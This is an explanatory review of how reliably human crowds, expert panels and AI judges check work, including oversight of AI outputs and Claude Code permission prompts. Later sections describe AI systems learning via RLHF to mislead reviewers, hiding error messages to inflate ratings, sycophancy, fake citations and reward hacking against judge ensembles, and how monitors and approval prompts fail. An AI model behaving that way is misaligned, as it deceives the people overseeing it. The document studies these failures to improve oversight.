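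The studies also differed in how much of each article raters saw. Godel and colleagues sent people the whole article, while Allen and colleagues showed only the headline and opening, and left out 299 of Facebook's articles because those parts contained no factual claim. Their crowd therefore always had a definite claim to judge. Reading the whole article may not help, because a false article can also supply false evidence for its headline. Sanderson and Tucker report that people's accuracy depends on whether they see the headline or the full text, but don't say which is better.

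Timing probably matters too. Many of Facebook's articles were months or years old, so the truth was often well established and some raters may have already known it. People who read a story on the day it appears can't rely on such knowledge.

Finally, the two studies measured success differently, so part of their disagreement would remain even if both had used the same articles. Allen and colleagues gave the crowd credit for placing articles in roughly the right order on a scale, and compared it with an easier benchmark. Godel and colleagues tested whether the crowd reached the same verdict as most of the fact-checkers, and judged a single fact-checker by almost the same test.

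### What happens when the crowd looks for evidence

In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, a third team, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate how misleading about 370 articles from the same two collections were. They divided the workers at random into three groups. The first group opened each article and rated it. The second also had to search for evidence and paste in a link to the best they found. The third did no searching, but read up to four links that people in the second group had found. Each article received 54 ratings from each group, 18 each from liberals, moderates and conservatives.

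Four experienced journalists also rated the articles. Resnick and colleagues set one journalist aside and tested how well different panels could predict that journalist's ratings. This makes the comparison between crowds and experts fair, because both are predicting the same person's ratings.

According to an earlier version of the paper, *Informed Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation*, crowds that did no research predicted a journalist's judgment better than one other journalist did, but not as well as the average of two. When the workers did research, a panel of 16 or more predicted it better than the average of three journalists. Asking workers to find evidence therefore improved the crowd by the equivalent of more than one journalist.

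| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues | Resnick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 207 that Facebook's software had flagged | 135 popular ones from low-quality sites | About 370 from both collections |
| What the crowd saw | Headline and opening | Full article | Full article, with or without outside evidence |
| When the crowd judged | Often months or years after publication | Within 72 hours | Weeks or more after publication |
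| Standard of truth | Three fact-checkers' ratings | Fact-checkers' most common verdict | One journalist's ratings |
| Crowd's result | Slightly below one more fact-checker | Clearly below one fact-checker with simple voting | Above one journalist without research, above three with it |

People who searched for evidence themselves agreed with the journalists more closely than people who read links that others had found. One possible reason is that the readers all had the same few links, so one misleading link could mislead everyone, whereas people who searched separately found a wider range of evidence. Searching may also make people think harder. Both searching and reading the links reduced disagreement between liberals and conservatives.

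Some of the benefit may have come from who stayed in the study. Only 28% of the people assigned to do research passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those assigned just to read, because the research instructions were more complicated and more people dropped out. The people who remained may have been more careful to begin with.

The study also does not settle the question of timing. Workers rated the articles in March 2020, and the articles taken from Godel and colleagues dated from mid-November to early February. By March, a search might have turned up corrections that did not exist when the articles were new. A company that checks an AI system's answers before they go out is closer to Godel and colleagues' situation, unless the facts in the answers are already well documented.

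### Finding security flaws in code

Finding security flaws is harder than giving an opinion on a claim, because reviewers have to notice problems that nobody has pointed out to them. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a University of California, Berkeley dissertation, describes an experiment in which researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. The application had seven known flaws of three well-known types: SQL injection, flaws that let an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, and flaws that let an attacker make a logged-in user's browser send requests the user never intended.

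None of the 30 reviewers found all seven flaws. Their overall effectiveness was low and varied widely, even though they knew they were looking for security problems. Braz and colleagues found that people who aren't told to look for them can do far worse.

More experienced and better-educated developers were not noticeably better at the task. But with only 30 people, a correlation has to be about 0.36 or more to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that its most experienced or best-educated reviewer is its best one. Testing how many planted flaws each person finds would be a better guide.

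Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. This suggests that reviewers differed partly in how readily they raised objections, not only in how well they could tell good code from bad. Choosing reviewers by how many real flaws they find would therefore also bring in more false alarms.

No individual found everything, but that matters less if different people find different flaws. Suppose each reviewer independently has a one-in-three chance of finding each of the seven flaws. One reviewer would almost never find all seven. The chance that a group would find them all between them is 37% with five reviewers, 88% with ten and 98% with 15. These figures are too optimistic when some flaws are harder to see than others. If each reviewer had only a 5% chance of noticing one particular flaw, ten reviewers would still miss it 60% of the time.

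*A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) studied reviews in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and found initial evidence in favour of having more than two reviewers look for security issues. But projects choose how many people review each change, and changes that look risky may attract more reviewers and also contain more flaws to find.

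### Judging what AI writes

Crowds did poorly in the most recent comparison with experts on AI-related work. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares the scores that experts, crowdworkers and two AI models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, gave summaries for coherence, relevance, fluency and consistency. A summary is normally considered consistent if the source text supports everything in it, so consistency is the criterion closest to factual accuracy.

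The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for less agreement than chance. On consistency, alpha with the experts was −0.35 for the crowd's median score and 0.65 for Gemma 3. The crowd's scores did not track the experts' on the other three criteria either, and the crowd seemed not to distinguish between the four criteria. The AI judges were also closer to the experts than the crowd was on coherence and relevance. On fluency, the crowd and both models had negative agreement with the experts.

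Alpha can be negative even if the crowd didn't prefer the worse summaries, because it also falls when people use the scale differently. If experts gave every summary a 5 and the crowd gave every summary a 3, alpha would be close to −1, even though the crowd had not put any pair in the wrong order. Something like this may have happened with consistency, where the experts' scores were mostly high and the crowd's were more spread out. A company could not use this crowd's scores in place of the experts', but the figures don't rule out that the crowd could pick the better of two summaries.

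A quick reviewer might find consistency hard to judge, even with everything needed on the screen, because it requires comparing the summary with its source statement by statement. A hurried reader can instead give a score based on how the summary sounds, which would also explain why a crowd gives similar scores for four different qualities.

Crowdworkers don't agree very well with one another about AI responses either. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) measures whether AI assistants support their users' ability to make their own choices. In the study, 468 people rated 900 responses, with about five raters per response. Agreement between one person's scores and the mean of the others', measured by alpha, averaged 0.32. OpenAI's o3 model agreed better with the mean human score, at 0.58. The study had no expert panel, but when the researchers reviewed cases where o3 and the crowd disagreed, they tended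 to side with o3. They suggest that the crowdworkers may have lacked knowledge of the subject or spent too little time.

Experts are an imperfect standard for this kind of work because they sometimes disagree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), pairs of experts judged whether responses by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 professional tasks met each criterion on a list. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.589, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each expert marked half of the criteria as met, that would mean they agreed on about 79% of all the criteria. OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

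No crowd could match both experts on the criteria where they disagree, so part of any gap between a crowd and an expert comes from disagreement among experts. But this disagreement can't explain the summary results, because Gemma 3 matched the experts fairly well on consistency.

### What predicts a crowd's success

The crowds did best when the evidence they needed was in front of them and easy to use. A headline, for example, contains everything needed to judge its mood. A crowd can still do well when its members have to look for the evidence, as the people who searched for evidence about news articles did, but searching makes each check slower and somewhat more like a deep review.

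For a majority vote to work, Condorcet's theorem also requires most people to do better than chance on most of the items. They did so on word meanings and probably on most of Facebook's articles. A security flaw that most reviewers overlook doesn't meet this condition, so it calls for the any-flag rule instead.

Similar accuracy among reviewers matters when the alternative is to rely on the best of them, but less so in a large crowd with no outstanding member. Allen and colleagues kept only the half of their participants who scored higher on political knowledge or on a test of careful thinking. A crowd of 26 chosen this way was not significantly more accurate, but the selected crowds needed only about half as many people to reach the fact-checkers' level of agreement.

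In most of these experiments, nobody was trying to fool the judges. Headline writers weren't hiding the mood of their headlines, and tumours don't adapt to radiologists. False news is a partial exception, because its writers often do want to deceive. Sanderson and Tucker contrast it with the crowd that guessed the weight of an ox at a country fair, where nothing was trying to mislead the guessers. But even the false-news writers did not see these raters' verdicts and rewrite their articles until they passed.

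Reinforcement learning from human ratings does something close to that to an AI system's answers. Some of this pressure may already have shaped the responses in the two AI benchmarks. None of the experiments measured a crowd's accuracy before and after a model trained on that crowd's ratings, so their results are most useful for predicting how well people will check work that nobody has optimised to win their approval.

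## Do people check less carefully when many others are checking?

The calculations for panels assumed that a reviewer's competence stays the same no matter how many other people are checking or how many items the reviewer has to read. But people may check less carefully when others are also checking or after reading fifty items, so adding checks could make each one worse.

A modest drop in each reviewer's accuracy can cancel the benefit of a panel. Three independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority verdict 90% of the time. If sharing the work lowers each reviewer's accuracy to 65%, the majority is right only 72% of the time, which is worse than one attentive reviewer at 80%. Three reviewers need to be right about 71% of the time each to match that single reviewer, and at 65% it takes seven.

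### Sharing responsibility

Psychologists call it *social loafing* when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. For example, people in a group clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested whether people supervising a machine check it less carefully when a partner is checking it too. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They had three tasks, two of which involved arithmetic and valves. In the third, an automatic system reported the state of a reaction chamber and what it planned to do, and participants could click to see the raw readings and check the report against them. Some participants worked alone. Others believed that a partner at a nearby desk was monitoring the same reports, and the researchers told them that only the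 pair's combined performance would count.

People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 reports on average, while people with a partner checked 85. Those with partners also checked slightly less over time, while those working alone checked slightly more. Together, two partners covered 125 reports, not significantly more than one person alone. Two people who each kept up the solo rate and chose reports independently would have covered about 137.

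The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest advantage for pairs. It also measured only how often people checked, because the automatic system never made a mistake. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reported two later experiments that did include failures. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs again did no better than individuals.

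A loss of that size removes most of the benefit of a second reviewer, even under the any-flag rule. Suppose a person working alone would find 80% of faults. A 25% reduction lowers that to 60%, and two independent reviewers who each find 60% would together find 84%. They would have found 96% if both had checked as carefully as they would alone.

In the same experiments, some of the people with partners expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. They monitored about as carefully as people working alone, and their pairs did better than individuals. A company could use a similar remedy by recording who approved each output and later telling reviewers which faults they had missed.

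The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that posting more guards at US nuclear facilities, as experts had urged after the attacks of 11 September 2001, could make them less secure. According to Cymek and colleagues, he calculated that if each added person lowered everyone's reliability by about 15%, crews of two or three would be more reliable than one person, but larger crews would become less reliable.

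How soon that happens depends on whether the 15% means percentage points or a share of whatever reliability is left. Suppose one person alone would notice a problem 90% of the time, and it is enough for anyone in the crew to notice:

| Crew size | Each newcomer costs everyone 15 percentage points | Each newcomer costs everyone 15% of their remaining reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
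| 2 | 93.8% | 94.5% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| 4 | 90.8% | 96.0% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 95.8% |

In the middle column, a crew of five is already worse than one person, while in the right-hand column it takes a crew of 11 to be worse. The experiments on monitoring can't show which column is closer to the truth, because they compared individuals only with pairs.

Sagan described two other ways for redundancy to backfire. One fault can disable every guard at once, and people who feel well protected may take more risks. For example, a team might release AI-written code more freely because someone else will check it later. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including the shared fault.

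### When partners keep up their effort

People don't always put in less effort when they share a task. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews earlier evidence that loafing is more likely when nobody can tell who did what, when the partner is good at the task, and when one person's work merely duplicates the other's. In one earlier experiment, the second person to check a document spent less time and missed more errors if the first checker had been highly reliable, but not if the first had been less reliable. People sometimes work harder to make up for a weak partner.

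Cymek then tested whether it matters if the second reviewer can see the first one's verdict. Participants searched 320 noisy images that resembled mammograms for a few hidden letter Es. In the first experiment, partners could not see each other's marks, and nobody searched less carefully. Pairs found 6.4 of every nine targets (71%), compared with 3.6 for people working alone. That is slightly more than the 64% or so that two people working independently would have found between them. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 over the whole session compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

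In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that seemed to come from a partner but were scripted by Cymek. The marks were always correct until the last quarter of the session, when the imaginary partner missed every target. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, who knew that someone would see their work. The second inspectors also raised far fewer false alarms. But they searched about as long as people working alone, and in the last quarter they found about as many targets (3.1 of nine, compared with 3.2). Pairs still found 6.1 targets.

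Showing the first verdict therefore did little harm in this task. It did much more harm in an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, where participants had other jobs to do at the same time. Second inspectors in that experiment who could see a reliable partner's verdicts checked much less. A busy reviewer with a queue of AI outputs is probably closer to that situation. Hiding the first verdict until the second reviewer has answered takes almost no effort, and it also prevents copying.

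### When faults are rare

Reviewers can also become less likely to object because problems are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and co-authors drew attention to this in 2005 with a simulation of airport baggage screening. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that reducing the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed.

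Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of those cancers in the clinic. When six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in one session, where half the cases were positive, they missed 12%. A test session differs from a working day in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

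In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that making targets rarer had no consistent effect on *sensitivity*, which is how well people can tell targets from everything else. But it greatly raised their *criterion*, which is how much evidence they want before reporting a target. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

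A change in criterion can cause many misses without any loss of ability. Imagine that an AI system's sound outputs vary in how suspicious they look, following a bell curve, and that faulty outputs follow the same curve two standard deviations higher. A reviewer who objects to anything above the midpoint catches 84% of faults and objects to 16% of sound outputs. If the reviewer raises the bar by one standard deviation, those figures fall to 50% and 2%. For 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are faulty:

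| Reviewers | Faulty outputs caught (of 20) | Sound outputs held back (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| One, with the bar at the midpoint | 17 | 155 |
| One, with the higher bar | 10 | 22 |
| Two, with the higher bar, either of whom can object | 15 | 44 |

The reviewer with the higher bar makes far fewer errors in total, and most workplaces would probably be satisfied with that unless one of the ten missed faults proved serious. Adding a second reviewer under the any-flag rule catches half of those missed faults, if the two reviewers err independently.

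Studies disagree on whether people check less carefully when others are also checking. Chen and Howe report that when Wolfe's group had two people search the same images in 2007, the two tended to miss the same targets. Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips reached the opposite conclusion in *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*. In *It's not a tumor*, Corbett and Munneke also found that averaging two people's separate ratings improved detection. Their participants saw each image for half a second and rated from 0 to 100 whether it contained a target.

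The disagreement may come from differences between the targets. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026) distinguish misses that happen by chance from misses that happen because a particular target is hard to find. A second person can catch what the first missed by chance, but will often miss a hard target too. In Cymek's mammogram-like images, several participants found each target, so none was invisible, and pairs did well.

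### Planting faults to keep reviewers alert

Many obvious remedies for missing rare targets have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Researchers have made people wait before answering, shown them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at and split each image into two halves, but none of these removed the effect. Asking which item looks most like the target, instead of whether a target is there, did remove it. However, the misses returned when other researchers followed this question with "is it actually a target?"

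*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven approaches Wolfe's group tried in 2007 increased the detection of rare targets. In that approach, the researchers inserted bursts of images in which targets were common, and told people after each of these images whether they had been right. False alarms also rose.

Becker and colleagues scattered the extra targets through the task instead. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among similar shapes, and one image in ten contained a T. When 50 images with known targets were added to a block of 250 ordinary ones, the students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary images. False alarms stayed at about 2% or less, and the students searched a little longer before deciding that an image had no T.

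The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. When people had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved more on whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. So if a company plants wrong interest rates in its AI's answers, its reviewers may get better at noticing those but no better at noticing invented court cases.

Checking planted faults also takes time that could go to a second review. Chen and Howe compared these two uses of time. In one condition, two people searched every image, 4% of which contained a target, and a third person settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target to 44%. The planted targets probably increased both detections and false alarms, but there was no convincing evidence that people had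 become better at telling images with a target from images without one. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial.

The comparison may even have overstated the benefit of planted targets. It kept the number of images equal, but in the first experiment people took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image was clear when there were planted targets and 13.5 seconds when there were none, so some of the extra detections may have come from looking longer.

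Caruso and colleagues found that rarity shifted people's criterion more when they learned after every item whether they had been right, probably because a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers teaches people how rare targets are. Individual feedback might therefore prevent loafing but make reviewers even readier to approve, if most of it is praise for correct approvals. A later summary of the faults they missed looks safer, although the evidence on delayed summaries comes from a single publication.

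### Approving hundreds of prompts

Coding agents prompt users for permission repeatedly, and harmful requests are probably rare. Anthropic at first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because someone who rejects 3% of prompts could be rejecting exactly the ones that should be rejected.

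The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to object. This is weak evidence that they are inattentive to the prompts, because people can reject a safe plan when they would prefer a different one.

A better test is to insert a request that nobody should approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better.

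Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Those who got through that many prompts may have already been faster clickers, but the decline is consistent with fatigue. Reducing the number of prompts would not solve the problem alone, because five out of six testers approved the command early on.

Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, barely more than the classifier alone. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they should have caught about 16 of those 116.

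The classifier does worse outside this test. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic acknowledged then that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. The study of paid testers suggests that few people review prompts that carefully.

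### Handing the check to a model

Some people stop checking altogether. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Paid reviewers can also give the task to a language model, which is less visible. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and the style of the text that 33 to 46% had used a model. In a follow-up that year, Veselovsky and other co-authors estimated around 30% for a similar task. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that by about half. Models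 are much better and more widely used now, so the temptation has probably grown, although reviewers who only click on a verdict may be less tempted because that is less tedious than writing a summary.

When reviewers copy a model's answers, they can make a panel's majority vote less accurate, even if the model is as accurate as they are. Suppose reviewers and the model are each right 80% of the time, and reviewers who don't use the model make independent errors. When the model is wrong, everyone who copied it is wrong too. If 33% of a very large panel copied it, about 54% of the votes are still correct and the majority is right, but if 46% copied it, only about 43% of the votes are correct and the majority is wrong.

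The threshold is 37.5%. Above it, the panel's verdict always matches the model's, so a panel of thousands is right 80% of the time, the same as a single reviewer. The company could not detect the problem from individual accuracy records, because every reviewer still scores 80%. It would have to notice that its reviewers had started getting the same items wrong.

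## Which AI failures mislead every quick reviewer at once?

Reviewers who copy the same model will repeat its mistakes. But people who work alone and pay attention can also all get the same item wrong, if something about an AI system's output misleads them all. What a company should do about it depends on the cause:

| Failure | Why more quick reviewers don't help | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Training has made wrong answers convincing | The faults that remain are the ones most people miss | Testing answers against something other than people's approval |
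| Everyone sees the same incomplete evidence | Another reviewer sees nothing new | Showing reviewers the missing evidence |
| Everyone expects the system to be right | Another reviewer leans the same way | Letting reviewers investigate before they see the system's answer |
| The fault is a small bias across many decisions | Each decision looks reasonable | Comparing totals |

A system might also behave better when it can tell that someone is checking, in which case even a careful review would reveal little about how it behaves the rest of the time.

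### Answers that training has made convincing

When a developer trains a model on people's ratings, the faults that people notice become rarer much faster than the faults they miss. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 800 are sound, 180 are visibly faulty and 20 are convincingly faulty. A reviewer approves 90% of the sound answers, 20% of the visibly faulty ones and 80% of the convincing ones. As a crude stand-in for training, keep only the answers that one reviewer approves, then put the survivors in front of another reviewer and do the same again:

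| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answers | 800 | 720 | 648 |
| Visibly faulty answers | 180 | 36 | 7 |
| Convincingly faulty answers | 20 | 16 | 13 |
| Share of answers that are faulty | 20% | 7% | 3% |
| Share of faults that one reviewer catches | 74% | 62% | 42% |
| Share of faults that a majority of 11 catches | 89% | 69% | 36% |

Only 3% of the answers are now faulty, which is a large improvement. But the panel used to catch 89% of the faults and now catches 36%, fewer than one reviewer would. The reviewers are as good as before, but most of the remaining faults are ones that most reviewers miss, so the panel's past record no longer predicts its performance. Real training could have a larger effect than this filter, because it also changes how the model writes and can make convincing faults more common than they were at the start.

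Citations are a simple example, because an answer can look well sourced when it isn't. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the difference appears only when someone checks, an expensive step that developers skip when they collect preferences. A reviewer who opens the cited source can find the fault in a minute, but any number of reviewers who only read the answer may miss it.

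Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how such training affects human reviewers. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They used small, now long outdated models and had people judge the models' work from before and after training. In one task, 35 people each had three minutes per item to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument. In the other, ten students had ten minutes per item to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

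For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of passage, and the other imitated the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

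| Training reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely made the models' answers more correct. The last column covers only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The reviewers put at least as much effort into checking the trained models' answers. The readers used their full three minutes either way, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

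After training, reviewers accepted 65.1% of wrong answers on average, so at least 30% of those answers must have fooled more than half of the reviewers. The minimum of 30% applies if those answers fooled everyone and the rest fooled exactly half. The average of 41.0% before training could have arisen without any wrong answer fooling a majority. If every wrong answer had been equally convincing and reviewers had made independent errors, a majority vote of 11 reviewers would have accepted 27% of the wrong answers before training and 85% afterwards.

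More thorough testing could still expose the faults. Some of the trained model's faulty programs passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote but failed the benchmark's own set of about 34 tests per problem. Training on correctness instead of approval also made the models more accurate, and their remaining mistakes fooled people far less often. Wen and colleagues also adapted an automated detector that had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

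### Does ordinary training have this effect?

The experiment may exaggerate how much ordinary training misleads people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models in the reading task were never given the passage. The code also truncated the passages during training, leaving 86 to 88% of the examples without enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, although training could still teach it to sound right.

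Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for the version with general preferences, switched to a newer model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they withheld as much information as in the original setup but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human part of the study. Wen's team told them that the limited information was part of the design, because real raters can't check everything either.

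People in the original study accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. But the effect probably depended heavily on rewards from a judge that could not tell a right answer from a persuasive one. In the corrected run, the judge could see the passage, and training on its approval made the model much more accurate. So a company that trains on ratings should first find out whether its raters can see the evidence they need to check an answer.

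Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that user feedback has already led to this in products. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that satisfaction and misleading language rose together after training on feedback. More than 80% of a model's responses then earned a perfect satisfaction rating, but all four kinds of misleading language that the study measured became more common in its main test. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which preference data push a model towards flattery, and proposes using those conditions to audit reward models.

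### Why a panel of AI judges doesn't solve the problem

Developers can train a model on the average score from several AI judges, hoping a response that fools one judge won't fool the rest. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tried this with four judges and school mathematics problems. The model's accuracy improved at first, then declined with further training while the judges' average score kept rising.

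*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) explains why a failure can mislead every reviewer at once. Each judge's score for a response is the response's true quality plus an error, part of which all the judges share. Averaging over many judges cancels the individual errors but leaves the shared one.

Disagreement among the judges doesn't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates a response by two points, the scores look exactly as they would if the response were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can distinguish these cases from the judges' scores alone, so a developer needs some outside measure of quality. The same reasoning applies to human raters who share an error.

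The more responses the judges have to choose from, the more a shared error matters. Suppose a system writes *K* responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest average score. Leaving aside any error that is the same for every response, the average amount by which the judges overrate the winner is at most

√(2v · ln K)

where *v* is the variance of the judges' average error. If each judge's errors have a variance of 1 and any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, then *v* is 1 for a single judge and approaches 0.5 for an unlimited panel. With 32 responses to choose from, the limit is 2.6 points for one judge and 1.9 for the unlimited panel. With 1,024 responses, the unlimited panel's limit is also 2.6. The larger search has cancelled the whole benefit of the extra judges, at least as far as this limit goes.

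In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, a small model wrote 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems, and AI judges picked one attempt per problem. Only about 3% of the attempts were correct. The best single judge picked a correct attempt for 7.5% of the problems, and averaging five judges' scores raised this to 10%. Someone with an answer key could have picked a correct attempt for 37%. None of the more elaborate ways to combine the five scores was clearly better than a plain average.

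### What GPT-4o's testers noticed

Before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, its automated tests of behaviour gave generally good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The main warning came from some of the expert testers, designers of model behaviour who spend considerable time talking to each new version before release. They said this one felt slightly off.

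OpenAI chose the users' ratings over the experts' impressions, and later called that "the wrong call". Users' ratings had also been a reward in training, so good ratings from test users were weak evidence that the update was better. They may have shown only that the model had learned to give answers people like.

However, the experts did not diagnose the fault. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Testers may well have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be fine, and a single failure can't show how often such doubts are justified. But a vague objection from someone who has spent hours with a model is a good reason to investigate further, and a test for sycophancy might have resolved the doubts before the release.

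OpenAI has since said that it will add such tests and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when user ratings are good. It also plans to give more weight to hands-on testing.

### When everyone sees the same part of the evidence

In 2017, OpenAI described an experiment in which people trained simulated robots by comparing pairs of short video clips and choosing the clip in each pair that came closer to the goal. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) adds that the people judging it saw the scene from a single viewpoint.

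A hundred people watching the same clip would probably have made the same mistake, but one person with a second camera angle could have corrected it. OpenAI added visual cues that made depth easier to judge, rather than hiring more raters.

In Dietrich and List's example, a gust of wind misleads the jury by accident, and fooling the jury doesn't make such gusts more common. But if training rewards a robot whenever it appears to hold the object, misleading clips become more common, so even the largest panel becomes less accurate.

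*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem mathematically. The evaluator in the paper sees only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest and rates the system accordingly. The paper gives the example of ChatGPT's users, who rate its answers without seeing the online material it has read. Someone who reads an agent's summary of its work instead of the full record is in a similar position.

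The evaluator can overestimate or underestimate how well the system did. Lang and colleagues assume that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. They prove that if the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator isn't the best behaviour, training on the evaluator's ratings leads to at least one of two problems. In *deceptive inflation*, the system gets better ratings by making the evaluator overestimate it more. In *overjustification*, the system makes the evaluator underestimate it less, but does worse work as a result. An example of overjustification would be a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly hour with their supervisor proving how hard they worked, which leaves no time to plan what to do next.

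Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose the user assigns a value of 0 to no attempt, −5 to a failure with a visible error and −8 to a hidden failure. When the log is empty, the user thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried. The user therefore values an empty log at 0.2 × (−8) = −1.6, which is better than −5, so training rewards the assistant for hiding its failures. Training stops rewarding this only when the user thinks an empty log is more than 62.5% likely to mean a hidden failure.

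Telling reviewers to be more suspicious can therefore help, but it can also cause overjustification. In another of the paper's examples, a successful installation produces no message, and a suspicious user assumes that nothing happened. The assistant then learns to produce a long log that the user doesn't want to read. A reliable way to check whether the software is installed would be better.

A company that can't show its reviewers everything can at least account for what they couldn't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary training failed to find the best behaviour. Training that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found the best behaviour in three of them, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, more raters would not have helped. A success looked the same to the evaluator whether or not the assistant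 had been set to hide errors, so even unlimited ratings couldn't show how much the evaluator would have minded the difference.

### Trusting a model that is usually right

Reviewers can also miss a fault they are able to find, because they expect the system to be right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people knew that a model was usually, but not always, correct.

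In one experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave their own answer, talked to GPT-3.5 and then answered again, which took about seven minutes per question. By design, the model's own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after the conversation, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time.

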